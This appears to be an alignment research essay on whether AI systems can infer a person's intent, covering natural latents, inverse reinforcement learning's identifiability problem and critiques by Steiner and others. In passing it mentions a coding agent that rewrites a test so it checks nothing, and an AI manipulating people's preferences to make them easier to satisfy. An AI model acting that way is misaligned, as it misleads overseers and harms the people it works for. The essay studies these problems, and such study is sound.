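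Human text also contains explicit statements about intent, whereas the orbit training data listed coordinates and never mentioned force. People constantly write about what they meant, what they were hoping for and why they were disappointed, and a language model has to predict these statements too.

However, a model trained on text about a concept may still fail to apply it. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions of a planet at 450 moments, along with the strength of the force at ten of them. The prompt said that a planet was orbiting the sun, but not that the ten numbers were forces. The models' training data surely included a great deal about Newton, but most of their estimates for the other moments were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, newer models have replaced all three, and a human physicist would also have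 had to guess what the numbers were. So the result is at most a hint that a model might explain the phrase "she meant" and still fail to work out what someone meant in an unlabelled case.

Another of their experiments, on the board game Othello, bears more directly on intent. Networks trained to predict moves nearly always chose legal ones. When the researchers trained such networks further to reproduce the whole board, the results often contained mistakes, but these faulty boards frequently allowed the same moves as the real ones. The networks had kept enough information about the board to determine which moves could come next, and tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same moves.

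Prediction could blur people's aims in the same way. An engineer who wants her discount codes to charge the right amount and a colleague who only wants the tests to stop failing may type the same instruction. Telling them apart doesn't help a system that sees only instructions, but it does help if the data also include what each says after a coding agent rewrites a test so that it checks nothing. Bug reports, complaints and arguments over code contain many such reactions, so training on them puts some pressure on a language model to learn the difference. That pressure is weakest for differences people rarely write about, including those that show only in situations nobody has met yet.

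## When must two minds share a concept, and does intent qualify?

The Othello networks are one case of a general problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised. Two theories can agree on everything anyone could test and still explain it in completely different terms. An AI might predict an engineer's messages as well as her closest colleague could, yet have no concept that matches "what she wants".

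A version of this problem arises in factor analysis, a method psychologists use to explain many test scores by a few hidden traits. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) treats factor analysis as a minimal model of the networks that learn hidden variables from data. Even when researchers know how many hidden factors there are and have chosen one of the equivalent ways of mixing them, they cannot fully determine the factors themselves. Two psychologists could agree on every prediction about test scores and still assign the same person different amounts of a trait.

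### Two agents, one set of predictions

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell work out when this kind of mismatch is impossible. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each model the same events. The events come in two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as what the engineer types on Monday and what she types on Thursday. Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the events into these parts and on the probability of every combination of X₁ and X₂, but they may disagree about everything else.

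Each of them explains the messages with a latent variable, written Λ. Alice's might be the engineer's intent, while Bob's might be a quantity with no name in English. Alice wants to know whether her latent translates into Bob's ontology, meaning that anyone who knew Bob's latent could work out hers without seeing the messages. She can't look inside Bob's model, so she wants a guarantee that covers every latent he might have, provided it accounts for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂.

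### Mediation and redundancy

That restriction is called mediation. A latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ if the two are independent of each other once its value is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Wentworth and Lorell's example is a die with an unknown bias. Early rolls help predict later ones only because they are evidence about the bias, so someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about later rolls from them. The condition applies to each agent's own model, so it is enough that Bob's model treats X₁ and X₂ as independent given his latent.

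Redundancy is the condition that either part alone is enough to work out the latent. There must be a rule f₁ that reads its value off X₁ and a rule f₂ that reads the same value off X₂:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

For example, if a photograph of a bicycle is cut into small patches, any patch of the bicycle's frame shows its colour, so the colour is redundant over the patches.

A variable can meet one condition without the other. The patches also share the lighting, so knowing the colour may not make them independent. Conversely, knowing a die's bias makes its rolls independent, but one roll isn't enough to determine the bias.

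A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Measuring any moderately large chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so the temperature is redundant over the chunks. It also mediates between chunks that aren't too close together, because molecular motion is chaotic and their detailed states are nearly independent once the temperature is known.

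Real cases like this one satisfy the conditions only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall in bits of uncertainty, or entropy (H). A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, a toss that lands heads 90 percent of the time has 0.47 bits, and a certain outcome has none. The redundancy error, ε<sub>red</sub>, is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing only one part. The mediation error, ε<sub>med</sub>, is the number of bits that X₁ reveals about X₂ to someone who already knows the latent.

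### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem connects the two conditions. If Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and another latent, Λ′, is redundant over them, then Λ determines Λ′.

They explain that any information X₁ and X₂ share must pass through the mediator. Each reveals the value of Λ′, so the mediator must contain that value.

In the exact case, once Λ is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal Λ′, so they always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, just as two separately tossed coins can match every time only if each always lands the same way up. So each value of Λ allows only one value of Λ′, and anyone who knows Λ can work out Λ′.

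If the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε<sub>med</sub> + 2ε<sub>red</sub>

The left side is the uncertainty that remains about the redundant variable given the mediator. The right side counts the mediator's error once and the redundancy error twice, once for each of the two parts.

Wentworth and Lorell test the bound on a biased coin. Carol considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She tosses the coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority side is nearly redundant, because it is almost always the same in both batches.

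The exception is a coin that is nearly fair. A thousand tosses determine the bias to within roughly 0.03, so the doubtful cases are biases between about 0.47 and 0.53, which make up 6 percent of the possibilities. In those cases there is about one bit of uncertainty about the majority side in the other batch. Averaged over all possible biases, that is about 0.06 bits, and the full calculation gives 0.058. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about the majority side.

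The majority side is not a natural latent, though. Suppose Carol knows that both batches came up mostly heads. If she then learns that the first contained 900 heads, she will expect about 900 in the second, so the majority side leaves much of the connection between the batches unexplained. A rounded value of the bias does better, because she can nearly determine it from either batch, and once she knows it, learning the results of one batch changes little about what she expects from the other.

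### Only natural latents carry a guarantee

Suppose Alice's latent is natural, and therefore redundant. Bob's latent is a mediator by assumption, so it determines hers. Alice has this guarantee without knowing anything else about Bob's model.

The second theorem shows that Alice can get this guarantee only if her latent satisfies the redundancy condition. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent by storing Monday's messages word for word. This latent mediates trivially, because once Monday's messages are known, no uncertainty about them remains that could be correlated with Thursday's. If Alice's latent has to be a function of any latent Bob might use, it must be a function of X₁. By the same argument it must be a function of X₂, and the redundancy condition requires exactly these two things.

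The argument assumes that Alice's latent mediates too. Without this assumption, she could meet the requirement with a useless "concept" that has the same value whatever happens, since anyone could translate it.

Bob's latent is guaranteed to determine Alice's, but Alice's may not determine Bob's. His may contain much more information, as the recording does. If Bob's latent is also natural, each determines the other, and they differ only in how they label the same distinctions. *Natural Latents* therefore describes a natural latent as both the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable.

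### One bit of intent

An invented example shows how the conditions apply to intent. All its numbers are assumptions, chosen for simplicity.

Suppose the engineer who asked for passing tests wants either checkout code that works or only a clean test report to show her manager. The two are equally likely, so her intent is one bit. She makes remarks while the agent works. If she wants working code, each remark has a 90% chance of being about what customers pay. If she wants a clean report, each remark has a 90% chance of being about the report. Given her intent, the remarks are independent.

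Her intent therefore mediates exactly between any two sets of remarks. Redundancy depends on how many remarks each set contains. Someone who has seen a single remark guesses her intent correctly 90 percent of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. With more remarks, the best guess is the intent that most of them suggest.

| Remarks in each batch | Chance that the best guess is wrong | Uncertainty about her intent after one batch | Most uncertainty possible for someone who knows Bob's latent |
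|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.94 bits |
| 3 | 2.8% | 0.14 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 5 | 0.9% | 0.04 bits | 0.09 bits |

The last column gives the theorem's bound when Bob's latent mediates exactly. For single remarks the bound is nearly useless, because it allows 0.94 bits of uncertainty about a one-bit variable, which is almost the maximum. For batches of five, it guarantees that any such latent leaves little uncertainty about the variable.

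So the engineer's intent is redundant over batches of her behaviour, but not over single acts. *Natural Latents* makes a similar point about the die. Treating 1,000 rolls as 1,000 separate observations gives a poor bound, because the proven error grows with the number of parts. Comparing the first 500 rolls with the last 500 gives a much better one.

The same calculation suggests that long-lasting aims are again more likely to qualify, because they influence more remarks. The strength of the evidence also matters. If each remark pointed to her real intent only 60 percent of the time, five remarks would still leave 0.87 bits of uncertainty. The 60 percent figure is arguably more realistic for an engineer who types "get the tests to pass" and little else, since those words fit either aim.

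### A belief that shows in both batches

The example assumed that only the engineer's intent connects her remarks, but real remarks have other common causes. If she also believes that the launch will slip to Monday, for example, her messages will probably be less urgent all week, whichever result she wants.

Suppose she has a 50 percent chance of holding the belief, whatever her intent, and the tone of each batch of five remarks has an 80 percent chance of correctly showing whether she holds it. Two batches will then suggest the same thing about her belief 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), compared with 50 percent if they were unrelated. Intent alone therefore no longer mediates between the batches, because Monday's messages still give someone who knows her intent about 0.10 bits of information about Thursday's.

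Adding the belief to the latent restores mediation, because nothing else connects the batches. But it weakens redundancy, because a reading that is right only 80 percent of the time leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the belief. Which latent comes closer to satisfying both conditions depends on how much behaviour each half contains. The table compares halves of one batch with halves of ten batches, assuming that her intent and belief stay the same.

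| Size of each half | Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One batch | Intent alone | 0.10 bits | 0.04 bits |
| One batch | Intent and belief together | 0 | 0.77 bits |
| Ten batches | Intent alone | 0.88 bits | almost 0 |
| Ten batches | Intent and belief together | 0 | 0.07 bits |

Short stretches reveal little about the belief, so intent alone is the better approximate natural latent. Over long stretches, the belief is as easy to infer from either half as the intent is. Omitting it would then leave most of a bit of information unexplained, so the natural latent is close to intent and belief together. An assistant that works with the same person for months faces the long-stretch case, and it would have to account for many beliefs, as well as the person's habits, moods and vocabulary.

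In this case her intent is still redundant, so Bob's latent still determines it almost completely. But Alice loses the assurance that intent forms a unit in Bob's ontology. The combined latent has four possible values, one for each pairing of intent and belief. The theorems establish which four situations Bob can tell apart, but not how he groups them. The situations can be divided into two pairs in three ways: by what she wants, by whether she expects a delay, or by putting "wants working code and expects a delay" with "wants a clean report and expects no delay". English has no word for the third division, but there is no mathematical reason to prefer any of the three.

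### Recoverable is not the same as compact

Bob's word-for-word recording shows how weak the guarantee can be. The recording mediates, so the first theorem applies and the engineer's intent can be recovered from it, but Bob may still have no concept of intent. In the invented example, Alice could recover the intent by counting remarks. With real messages, she would need a way to tell which remarks point to which aim, which requires the understanding she had hoped to find in Bob. The recording is like the perfect simulation, which contains people's values without specifying which of its features they are.

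AI safety researchers Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner raised a sharper form of this objection in 2023, in a critique of Wentworth's earlier results on abstraction. Their example is a type of cryptographic function that scrambles messages so that each scrambled version corresponds to exactly one original, but recovering the original would take an impossible amount of computation. The scrambled version contains all the information in the original, yet it is no practical help to anyone who needs to read the original. When people say that two minds share a concept, they usually mean that translating between them is fairly easy, and that claim cannot be expressed in a theory about information alone.

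Wentworth agreed with this criticism at the time and said he was working on how minds encode abstractions. The 2025 theorems don't resolve it, because they show that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists but put no limit on how long it would take to compute or how hard it would be to find.

Other considerations make a compact representation more likely. One is the earlier argument that systems predicting through a narrow channel favour the smallest mediator over a word-for-word recording. *Natural Latents* adds an argument from robustness. A system that must keep working when any one of its inputs is missing or misleading will tend to rely on information that several inputs share, and a natural latent is the largest variable of this kind. An assistant is often in that situation, for example when it loses part of a conversation or reads a message with a typo.

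Wentworth and Lorell offer both arguments as intuitions, not theorems. The arguments support a compact representation of whatever variable satisfies the two conditions for a natural latent. If that variable is a blend of intent, beliefs and habits, a system under pressure to save space has a reason to keep the blend, but no obvious reason to store intent separately. It would have such a reason if its tasks also required it to predict things that depend on a person's intent but not on her beliefs.

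### Three conditions that real cases may not meet

Both theorems assume that Alice and Bob agree exactly on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂. Real people and AI systems will agree only roughly. Wentworth has acknowledged that the results don't always survive small disagreements about the observations, although he expects other versions of the mathematics to avoid this problem in some cases. The 2025 paper proves robustness to errors in mediation and redundancy, not to this kind of disagreement. The theorems also don't cover an AI that predicts the engineer far better than her colleagues do.

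A natural latent may also not exist. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent apart from some fact on which they always agree. The engineer's messages, like anyone else's, don't meet this condition. To meet it, her possible Monday messages and possible Thursday messages would have to sort into matching piles, so that the two messages in any week always came from matching piles and were otherwise unrelated.

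Approximate natural latents are easier to find than exact ones, but they aren't guaranteed either. In the invented example with only one remark on each day, her intent leaves a redundancy error of 0.47 bits. Using Monday's remark as the latent removes the mediation error, but Thursday's remark then leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty about it. A constant latent has no redundancy error, but leaves 0.32 bits of the connection between the remarks unexplained. These errors are large for the obvious candidates, which each carry at most one bit.

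Some of the five things that "what the operator wants" could refer to are poor candidates for a similar reason. What the engineer would want after informed reflection can be redundant over her messages only to the extent that she already shows it, whereas her approval shows in nearly every reaction she has. The conditions therefore select whatever shows in many separate pieces of behaviour, rather than the target a designer would choose. A wish to see a clean report can meet them as well as a wish for working code.

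The third difficulty concerns the size of the errors. Wentworth and Lorell's strict redundancy condition requires each part to nearly determine the value of the latent. They had earlier used a looser condition, which requires only that X₂ add nothing about the latent to what X₁ already shows. This is easier to check in data, but it allows latents padded with irrelevant noise. In 2025 they thought they had proved that if some latent meets the looser condition, then some latent also meets the stricter one, with errors at most about nine times as large. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a mistake in the proof.

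In 2026 Lorell published a new proof, produced with the help of language models and checked by computer. It allows the total error to grow by a factor of 1,771. Others have since reported a factor of 96, and experiments suggest the true factor may be about 2. The difference matters for something as small as one bit of intent. If a latent of the looser kind had a total error of 0.01 bits, a factor of 96 would allow an error of 0.96 bits for the stricter kind, which guarantees almost nothing, while a factor of 2 would allow 0.02 bits.

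### Which criticisms the 2025 paper answers

Chan, Lang and Jenner raised several other objections in 2023, some of which the 2025 paper addresses. One was that the existing theorems described an infinite limit, while people care about abstractions at ordinary distances. Wentworth's earlier "telephone theorem", for example, concerns the information that survives as a message passes through an endless series of steps. A gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away, but information about it is lost in noise long before it reaches another galaxy. Information about the intent behind a request to fix two tests is lost over an even shorter distance.

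The 2025 theorems resolve this objection because they apply to as few as two observations and quantify the error, as the coin example shows. In an earlier post, also called *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell had described the handling of approximation as a major piece missing from previous work.

The critics also complained that several claims about redundant information had only rough proof sketches. The 2025 paper sets out its definitions and proves both theorems in full, so this complaint no longer applies to its central results.

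The critics' objection about the choice of variables has held up better. Imagine two particles that are always either both to the left of some point or both to the right of it. Each particle's position reveals which side they are on, so that information is redundant. But a physicist can also describe the pair by their midpoint and the distance between them. The distance reveals nothing about the side, so the redundancy disappears. Both descriptions are common in physics, and the critics saw no general way to decide which is right.

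Wentworth replied that the world's layout in space and time strongly favours some divisions over others, since no mind's senses naturally mix five distant places. The critics remained doubtful, because the midpoint description seems reasonable too. The 2025 paper assumes that Alice and Bob have found a division they agree on, so it does not resolve the difficulty.

Two minds could easily disagree about how to divide the evidence of a person's intent. Alice might divide the engineer's record into the first and second halves of the week, while Bob might divide it into what the engineer writes and what she does. Suppose the engineer never mentions customers in writing, but opens the checkout page every day to see whether the price is right. Her concern for customers is redundant over Alice's halves because it shows in both, but it isn't redundant over Bob's because her messages alone don't reveal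 it. Dividing by time seems more natural for most purposes, but a system that sees only her messages can't divide the full record that way, and her concern doesn't show in the part it has.

The critics also doubted that the theorems supported the whole hypothesis. They distinguished the claim that some small body of information contains all the concepts minds use from the claim that those concepts form a fairly distinct set, without endless intermediate versions. For example, any patch of a gear reveals its rotation speed and temperature, and therefore any quantity calculated from the two. One such quantity is the speed multiplied by the square of the temperature, which nobody uses as a concept.

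The 2025 theorems rule out such a mixture as a natural latent by itself, because it doesn't make the patches independent. But they don't single out speed and temperature as separate concepts, because the natural latent is the pair, in any equivalent form. Likewise, they don't separate the engineer's intent from her belief about the launch. A theory that explained why minds treat speed and temperature as two things might also explain why they would separate what someone wants from what she expects, but the 2025 paper doesn't provide one.

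Finally, the critics found it worrying that Wentworth called the hypothesis an empirical claim but had run no major experiments almost two years after announcing a project to test it. The 2025 paper is mathematical, and its main calculation concerns an imaginary coin. It cites others' findings that different networks learn similar representations, but doesn't measure whether any network contains a natural latent. Wentworth also doesn't expect a quick test on language models, the most obvious systems to try. He has said that anyone who tries to apply this work directly to them has probably misunderstood natural abstractions, language and intelligence.

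## Can observed behaviour single out one account of what a person intends?

In the invented example with batches of remarks, the engineer's intent was one bit that helped produce everything she typed, so Alice and Bob had a definite answer to find. Real observers can't be sure there is one. What people do depends on both what they want and how well they pursue it, and an observer sees only the combined effect. Someone who misses a train may have wanted to catch it and left too late, or may never have wanted to go.

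Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring people's goals from their behaviour. Researchers usually assume that people choose whatever serves their goals best, perhaps with some random error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) object in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that many human errors are systematic. If a man forgets the same appointment every week, a method that allows only for random errors will infer that he wants to miss it. To avoid this, the method has to infer what he wants and how he chooses at the same time, and Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether behaviour could ever determine both.

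### One man, five accounts

A policy, π, is a complete rule for what someone would do in every situation, including those that never arise. A reward function, R, scores each action in each situation between −1 and 1 for how much the person wants it. A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy. It represents how the person gets from wants to actions, including their skill, bias and forgetfulness. A planner-reward pair is compatible with someone's behaviour if p(R) = π, meaning that a person with those wants and that way of choosing would do exactly what this person does.

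Suppose a man takes the stairs to his office every morning and the lift every day after lunch. At least five pairs are compatible with this behaviour.

| Account | What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Stairs in the morning, lift after lunch | Picks what he wants most |
| Anti-rational | Lift in the morning, stairs after lunch | Picks what he wants least |
| Habit | Nothing | Does the same thing whatever he wants |
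| Everyday | Exercise | Picks what he wants most in the morning, but is too tired after lunch and takes the lift regardless |
| Everyday, reversed | To avoid exercise | Picks what he wants least in the morning, but is too tired after lunch and takes the lift regardless |

Most people would choose the everyday account, perhaps after hearing him sigh as he pressed the lift button, but the sigh is also behaviour, and each of the other accounts can include it. Under the rational account, for example, he could sigh because he enjoys it.

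Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed policy. They also assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching a person for longer, or in other settings, wouldn't help. Some other ambiguities are much milder. For example, doubling every score in a reward function doesn't change what a person prefers.

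The choice of account matters because it changes what an assistant would do. The assistant might suggest the stairs after lunch if it used the everyday account, but would hold the lift if it used the rational one. The paper cites a 2017 result that limits how well an assistant can hedge. Suppose the best and worst things it could do for a reward function R differ in value by D. Whatever it does, its shortfall from the best result if R is correct and its shortfall if −R is correct add up to D. An assistant that can't rule out either R or −R must therefore risk a loss of at least D/2, which is half of the worst possible loss.

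A commenter on Armstrong's essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives two more concrete examples. An AI might conclude that someone who drinks coffee every day would prefer not to, and drinks it only out of weakness. It might likewise conclude that people want heroin, since they would seek it eagerly after trying it, and that they are mistaken to avoid it now.

### Why the simplest account isn't the right one

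When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. This length depends on the programming language, and for any account, someone could design a language that expresses it in a single symbol. Their argument therefore applies only to languages in which basic operations, such as "pick the largest" or "put a minus sign in front", are short.

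Suppose the shortest program for the man's policy is 1,000,000 bits long. Adding the instruction "apply the planner to the reward" turns any program for a compatible pair into a program for the policy. If that instruction takes 50 bits, no compatible pair can have a program shorter than 999,950 bits. The habit account comes very close to this limit, because it needs only the program for the policy, a reward of zero and a few bits for "ignore the reward". The rational account is only slightly longer, because its reward function runs the policy and gives a score of 1 to whatever the policy does. The anti-rational account is the rational account with two minus signs added.

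The length of the everyday account is less certain. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer, because it has to specify which of the man's choices are errors and how large each error is. Their example is anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. In one experiment, the number was the last digits of people's social security numbers. A full account of a person would have to include how strong the effect is in that person and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine.

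People also disagree about what counts as an error. The paper cites studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and others in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, with some changing their minds after hearing an argument. So an everyday account contains information about the person giving it as well as about the man. The paper presents all this as a conjecture, not a proof.

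The problem of the reversed account doesn't depend on that conjecture. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward turns the everyday account into its reverse. The programs for the two accounts therefore differ in length by a few bits at most, even though one describes a man who wants exercise and the other a man who wants to avoid it.

Changing the measure of simplicity helps only partly. A measure that also counts running time seems to penalise the rational account, which has to run the whole policy again for each action it considers. But it doesn't exclude the habit account, which runs as fast as the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This excludes the three simplest accounts, but allows mixtures, such as one in which a person acts from habit in some situations and with perfect rationality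 in the others.

### Normative assumptions

The paper concludes that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as choosing sensibly, which nobody could deduce from observations alone. In the example of the stairs, two would be enough to favour the everyday account. One is that people generally pursue what they want, and the other is that tiredness affects how well they pursue it more than it affects what they want.

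The theorem applies to human observers as well as machines. People constantly judge what others want and when they are mistaken, and they often agree. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. Armstrong has since added that these assumptions feel simple to us only because we can't stop making them, and that they are very hard to write as code.

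The result is now a standard caution in work on learning from people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites it for the claim that one generally can't robustly identify rewards from demonstrations. Asking people for their judgements instead of watching them act also requires assumptions. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) note that every method of this kind assumes some model of how people produce preferences, whether or not its designers say so. Their studies test whether researchers can influence people to express preferences in line with a chosen model, instead of fitting the model to the people as usual.

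### Would the argument also defeat physics?

A critic on an online forum for alignment research replied that if the argument showed that simplicity can't find people's wants, it would also show that simplicity can't find the laws of nature, which few philosophers of science would accept. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws and initial conditions, much as the paper explains a policy by a planner and a reward. Degenerate pairs exist here too, since one "law" could ignore the initial conditions and list every event that ever happens.

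The critic thinks the mistake is the conjecture that the everyday account is longer. It may be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. In the example above, the 1,000,000-bit program for the man's policy might already consist of a want for exercise combined with a realistic planner. The habit account would then contain the everyday account and be slightly longer.

One author answered that the everyday account contains extra information, because it can be used to calculate how far each choice falls short of what the person wants. That shortfall is always zero in the habit and rational accounts, and always as large as possible in the anti-rational account. The critic replied that this assumes what it is meant to prove, because if the shortest program for the policy already works through the planner and the reward, it contains the information about errors without having to be longer. The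 critic seems right. The authors' remaining evidence is that nobody has yet found a simple way to get from behaviour to errors, which is suggestive but weak.

However, the comparison with physics fails at another point. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. Both theories give the same predictions, so the choice between them makes no practical difference. Likewise, if physicists swapped the sign of every charge in their theory, every circuit would work as before. But an assistant that swapped the sign of what someone wants would do the opposite of what it should.

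The critic points out that physicists also need the right laws to say what would have happened if things had been different. But the man's policy already specifies what he would do in every such case, and the five accounts still agree. Even if the critic is right about program lengths, choosing the shortest account would mean relying on a difference of a few bits. "Pick the highest score" and "pick the lowest score" are about equally short in most programming languages, so the choice between the everyday account and its reverse could depend on which language is used.

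The critic doesn't expect simplicity to be enough. On this view, the shortest description of a real person's behaviour will probably come from a better theory of the brain and have many parts, none labelled "planner" or "reward". Somebody would then have to decide which parts an AI should serve and which it should correct.

### Does the brain settle it?

Another reply is that the paper leaves out most of the evidence. Two systems can have the same policy but work quite differently inside, and it makes more sense to describe some systems as wanting things than others. A commenter on Armstrong's earlier essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* gives the example of a retractable pen. Pressing its button changes whether it marks paper, but nobody would look for its reward function. The commenter suggests that a reward function properly applies to a system that predicts the results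 of its actions and picks the action with the best-scoring result, as a chess computer does.

By this standard, the accounts of the man on the stairs imply different things about his brain. If his brain represents his fitness, predicts what climbing will do for it, and sends him up the stairs because of that prediction, then the habit account is false, even though it correctly describes every step he takes. The reversed account implies that the state which makes him seek exercise is really a wish to avoid it. On Dennett's view, and many others, wanting something partly means being disposed to pursue it, so the reversed account depends on a misuse of the word "want". Armstrong and Mindermann could fairly call this a normative assumption, but hardly anyone would dispute it.

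An example in the paper's appendix gives some support to this reply. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. She can fold or call, and calling will probably win her the money. She calls. She may want the money, in which case she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls because it is above half. Or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by losing, in which case she estimates her chance from his confident manner and calls because it is below half. Her action is the same in both cases, but the procedures differ, so someone who could see which one she was running could tell what she wanted.

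This works only if the observer knows which part of the procedure stands for the cards and which for Bob's manner. The parts of a brain or a neural network aren't labelled, so the observer has to work this out. That is hard, but researchers can study it with ordinary scientific methods, by changing the cards or Bob's manner and seeing which parts respond.

Causal structure rules out the absurd accounts that the theorem relies on, but even a fully labelled mechanism doesn't always show whether something is a goal or an error. Replying to comments on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong mentions a chess program that goes to great lengths to keep its bishops. Its code assigns bishops a high, readable value, but that doesn't settle whether keeping bishops is one of the program's goals or whether its goal is to win and the programmer overvalued bishops by mistake. People raise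 the same question about themselves when they wonder whether they value tidiness or are merely anxious about mess.

### An instruction or a whole set of values

Formally, the theorem covers a single instruction too. An observer could say that the engineer who asked for passing tests wants them to keep failing and is very bad at asking for it. Her corrections and her relief when the checkout page works don't rule this out, because they are also behaviour, and a sufficiently perverse planner would fit them. But we can dismiss this reading by assuming only that people who ask for something usually want it, and that a correction is better evidence of what someone meant than the wording it corrects. People could hardly hold a conversation without these assumptions. The disagreements that Armstrong and Mindermann document concern other matters, such as which gamble is rational.

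A system can also avoid the theorem by answering a slightly different question: what would a competent colleague say she meant? Observation can answer this because it is about what people would say, and a system trained on human writing gets a great deal of practice at it. The system only has to reproduce the colleagues' assumptions, without proving them correct, and the answer is definite wherever the colleagues would agree.

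People agree less about deeper preferences. Friends of the daily coffee drinker may disagree about whether he really wants the coffee, and he may give different answers himself in the morning and at night. An AI that can influence him faces a further difficulty, which Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate with manipulative advertising. A system shows people adverts, observes that they buy the products, and concludes that they like them. The paper also shows that an AI may expect to gain by manipulating people even if it thinks their manipulated wants are unlikely to be their real ones. It only has to find a new want that is very easy to satisfy and barely interferes with satisfying the old ones.

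So the result seriously weakens the hope that behaviour alone reveals a person's values. For immediate intent, it shows only that a learner must get some shared human assumptions from somewhere. Human language contains many such assumptions.

### Steiner's objection: too many good concepts

The accounts that trouble Armstrong and Mindermann are mostly ones that nobody would endorse. Charlie Steiner, who also writes on AI alignment, worries about the case where many accounts are good. In *One problem with natural abstractions is there's too many of them*, he argues that people use many vocabularies to talk about each other, and that several concepts from these vocabularies are called "human values". If none of these concepts is a natural abstraction, a designer can't expect an AI to share them. But if one is, nearly all of them may be, and there may not even be clear boundaries between them.

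The same holds for the engineer's wants. Her manager may describe her as carrying out a plan, her friends as hating to let people down, and a psychologist as a collection of habits and worries. Each description predicts a good deal of what she does, and an AI that predicts her well might represent all of them. According to Steiner, the structure of the world would then provide most, but not almost all, of the information needed to pick out a concept. A designer would have to choose examples more carefully and would need a better way to tell good results from bad ones.

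Steiner goes further in *Goodhart: Endgame*, which discusses Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises hard for it. He rejects the usual picture of a gap between a person's true values and an AI's imperfect copy of them, because he denies that there are true values of this kind. A person is a physical system, and several models of that system can be acceptable at once. These models agree in familiar conditions and diverge in strange ones, where he thinks the notion of a person's preferences starts to break down. He therefore wants an AI to avoid pushing the world into such conditions, and to learn how people would like it to model them.

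Armstrong's description of how concepts extend to new cases is a little less pessimistic. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he says that a concept sometimes has one clear extension, sometimes several, and sometimes a mixture. How often an AI encounters concepts with several extensions depends on how far its work departs from what people have done before.

### Does efficiency narrow the field?

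*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* argues that some abstractions are more natural than others. A concept is more natural if learning algorithms favour it more strongly, with more weight given to algorithms that learn efficiently, and if it takes a simpler form inside efficient models of the world. AI systems would then be expected to use the most natural version of a concept, so the existence of other versions matters less. The author guesses that the most natural version of human values would be a minimal model of what the various models of them have in common, rather than the full set of values people would be happy for a powerful system to pursue.

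One commenter objected that this concedes the point, because the concept people want the AI to pursue is not the one it would naturally learn. When asked what the minimal model is for, the author said that making it an AI's goal would avoid an existential catastrophe, but gave no argument. The author also says in the essay that they are not confident in it.

Efficiency does rule out accounts like the word-for-word recording, and probably any account that treats each of the engineer's choices as a separate want. But ranking accounts by efficiency helps a designer only if one is clearly the most efficient. If two models of the engineer take up about the same space and predict her behaviour about equally well, different networks might learn different ones, or one network might learn both.

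Relevance to prediction has a more basic limit, because the best model for predicting someone needn't be the best for finding out which of their preferences to satisfy. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong calls the stance taken for the second purpose a "preference stance", in contrast to Dennett's intentional stance, which is taken for prediction. "She cuts corners on Fridays" predicts the engineer's behaviour equally well whether she wants to cut corners or regrets it as a lapse, so a learner that never observes her regret cannot tell which is true.

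A model of what the good models share seems more promising for ordinary requests, where they agree. It does not cover the cases where they differ, so an agent relying on it would at least have a reason to stop in those cases instead of guessing.

### The same engineer, two instructions

Suppose the coding agent has a year of records from the engineer's team. The engineer held back eleven releases because of faults at the checkout and let through about sixty others that had only minor faults. One model of her has the rule "customers must pay the right price", and another has the rule "no customer may pay more than the price we promised". Every fault that made her hold back a release had overcharged somebody, and none of the faults she let through affected prices, so both rules account for all her decisions. The rules are about equally short, and colleagues describing her might use either.

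On Thursday night the agent repairs the discount codes and finds another fault, which will let customers who combine two codes pay less than they should. Fixing it would take until Monday. Under the first rule the agent should delay Friday's launch, but under the second it should launch on time and report the fault.

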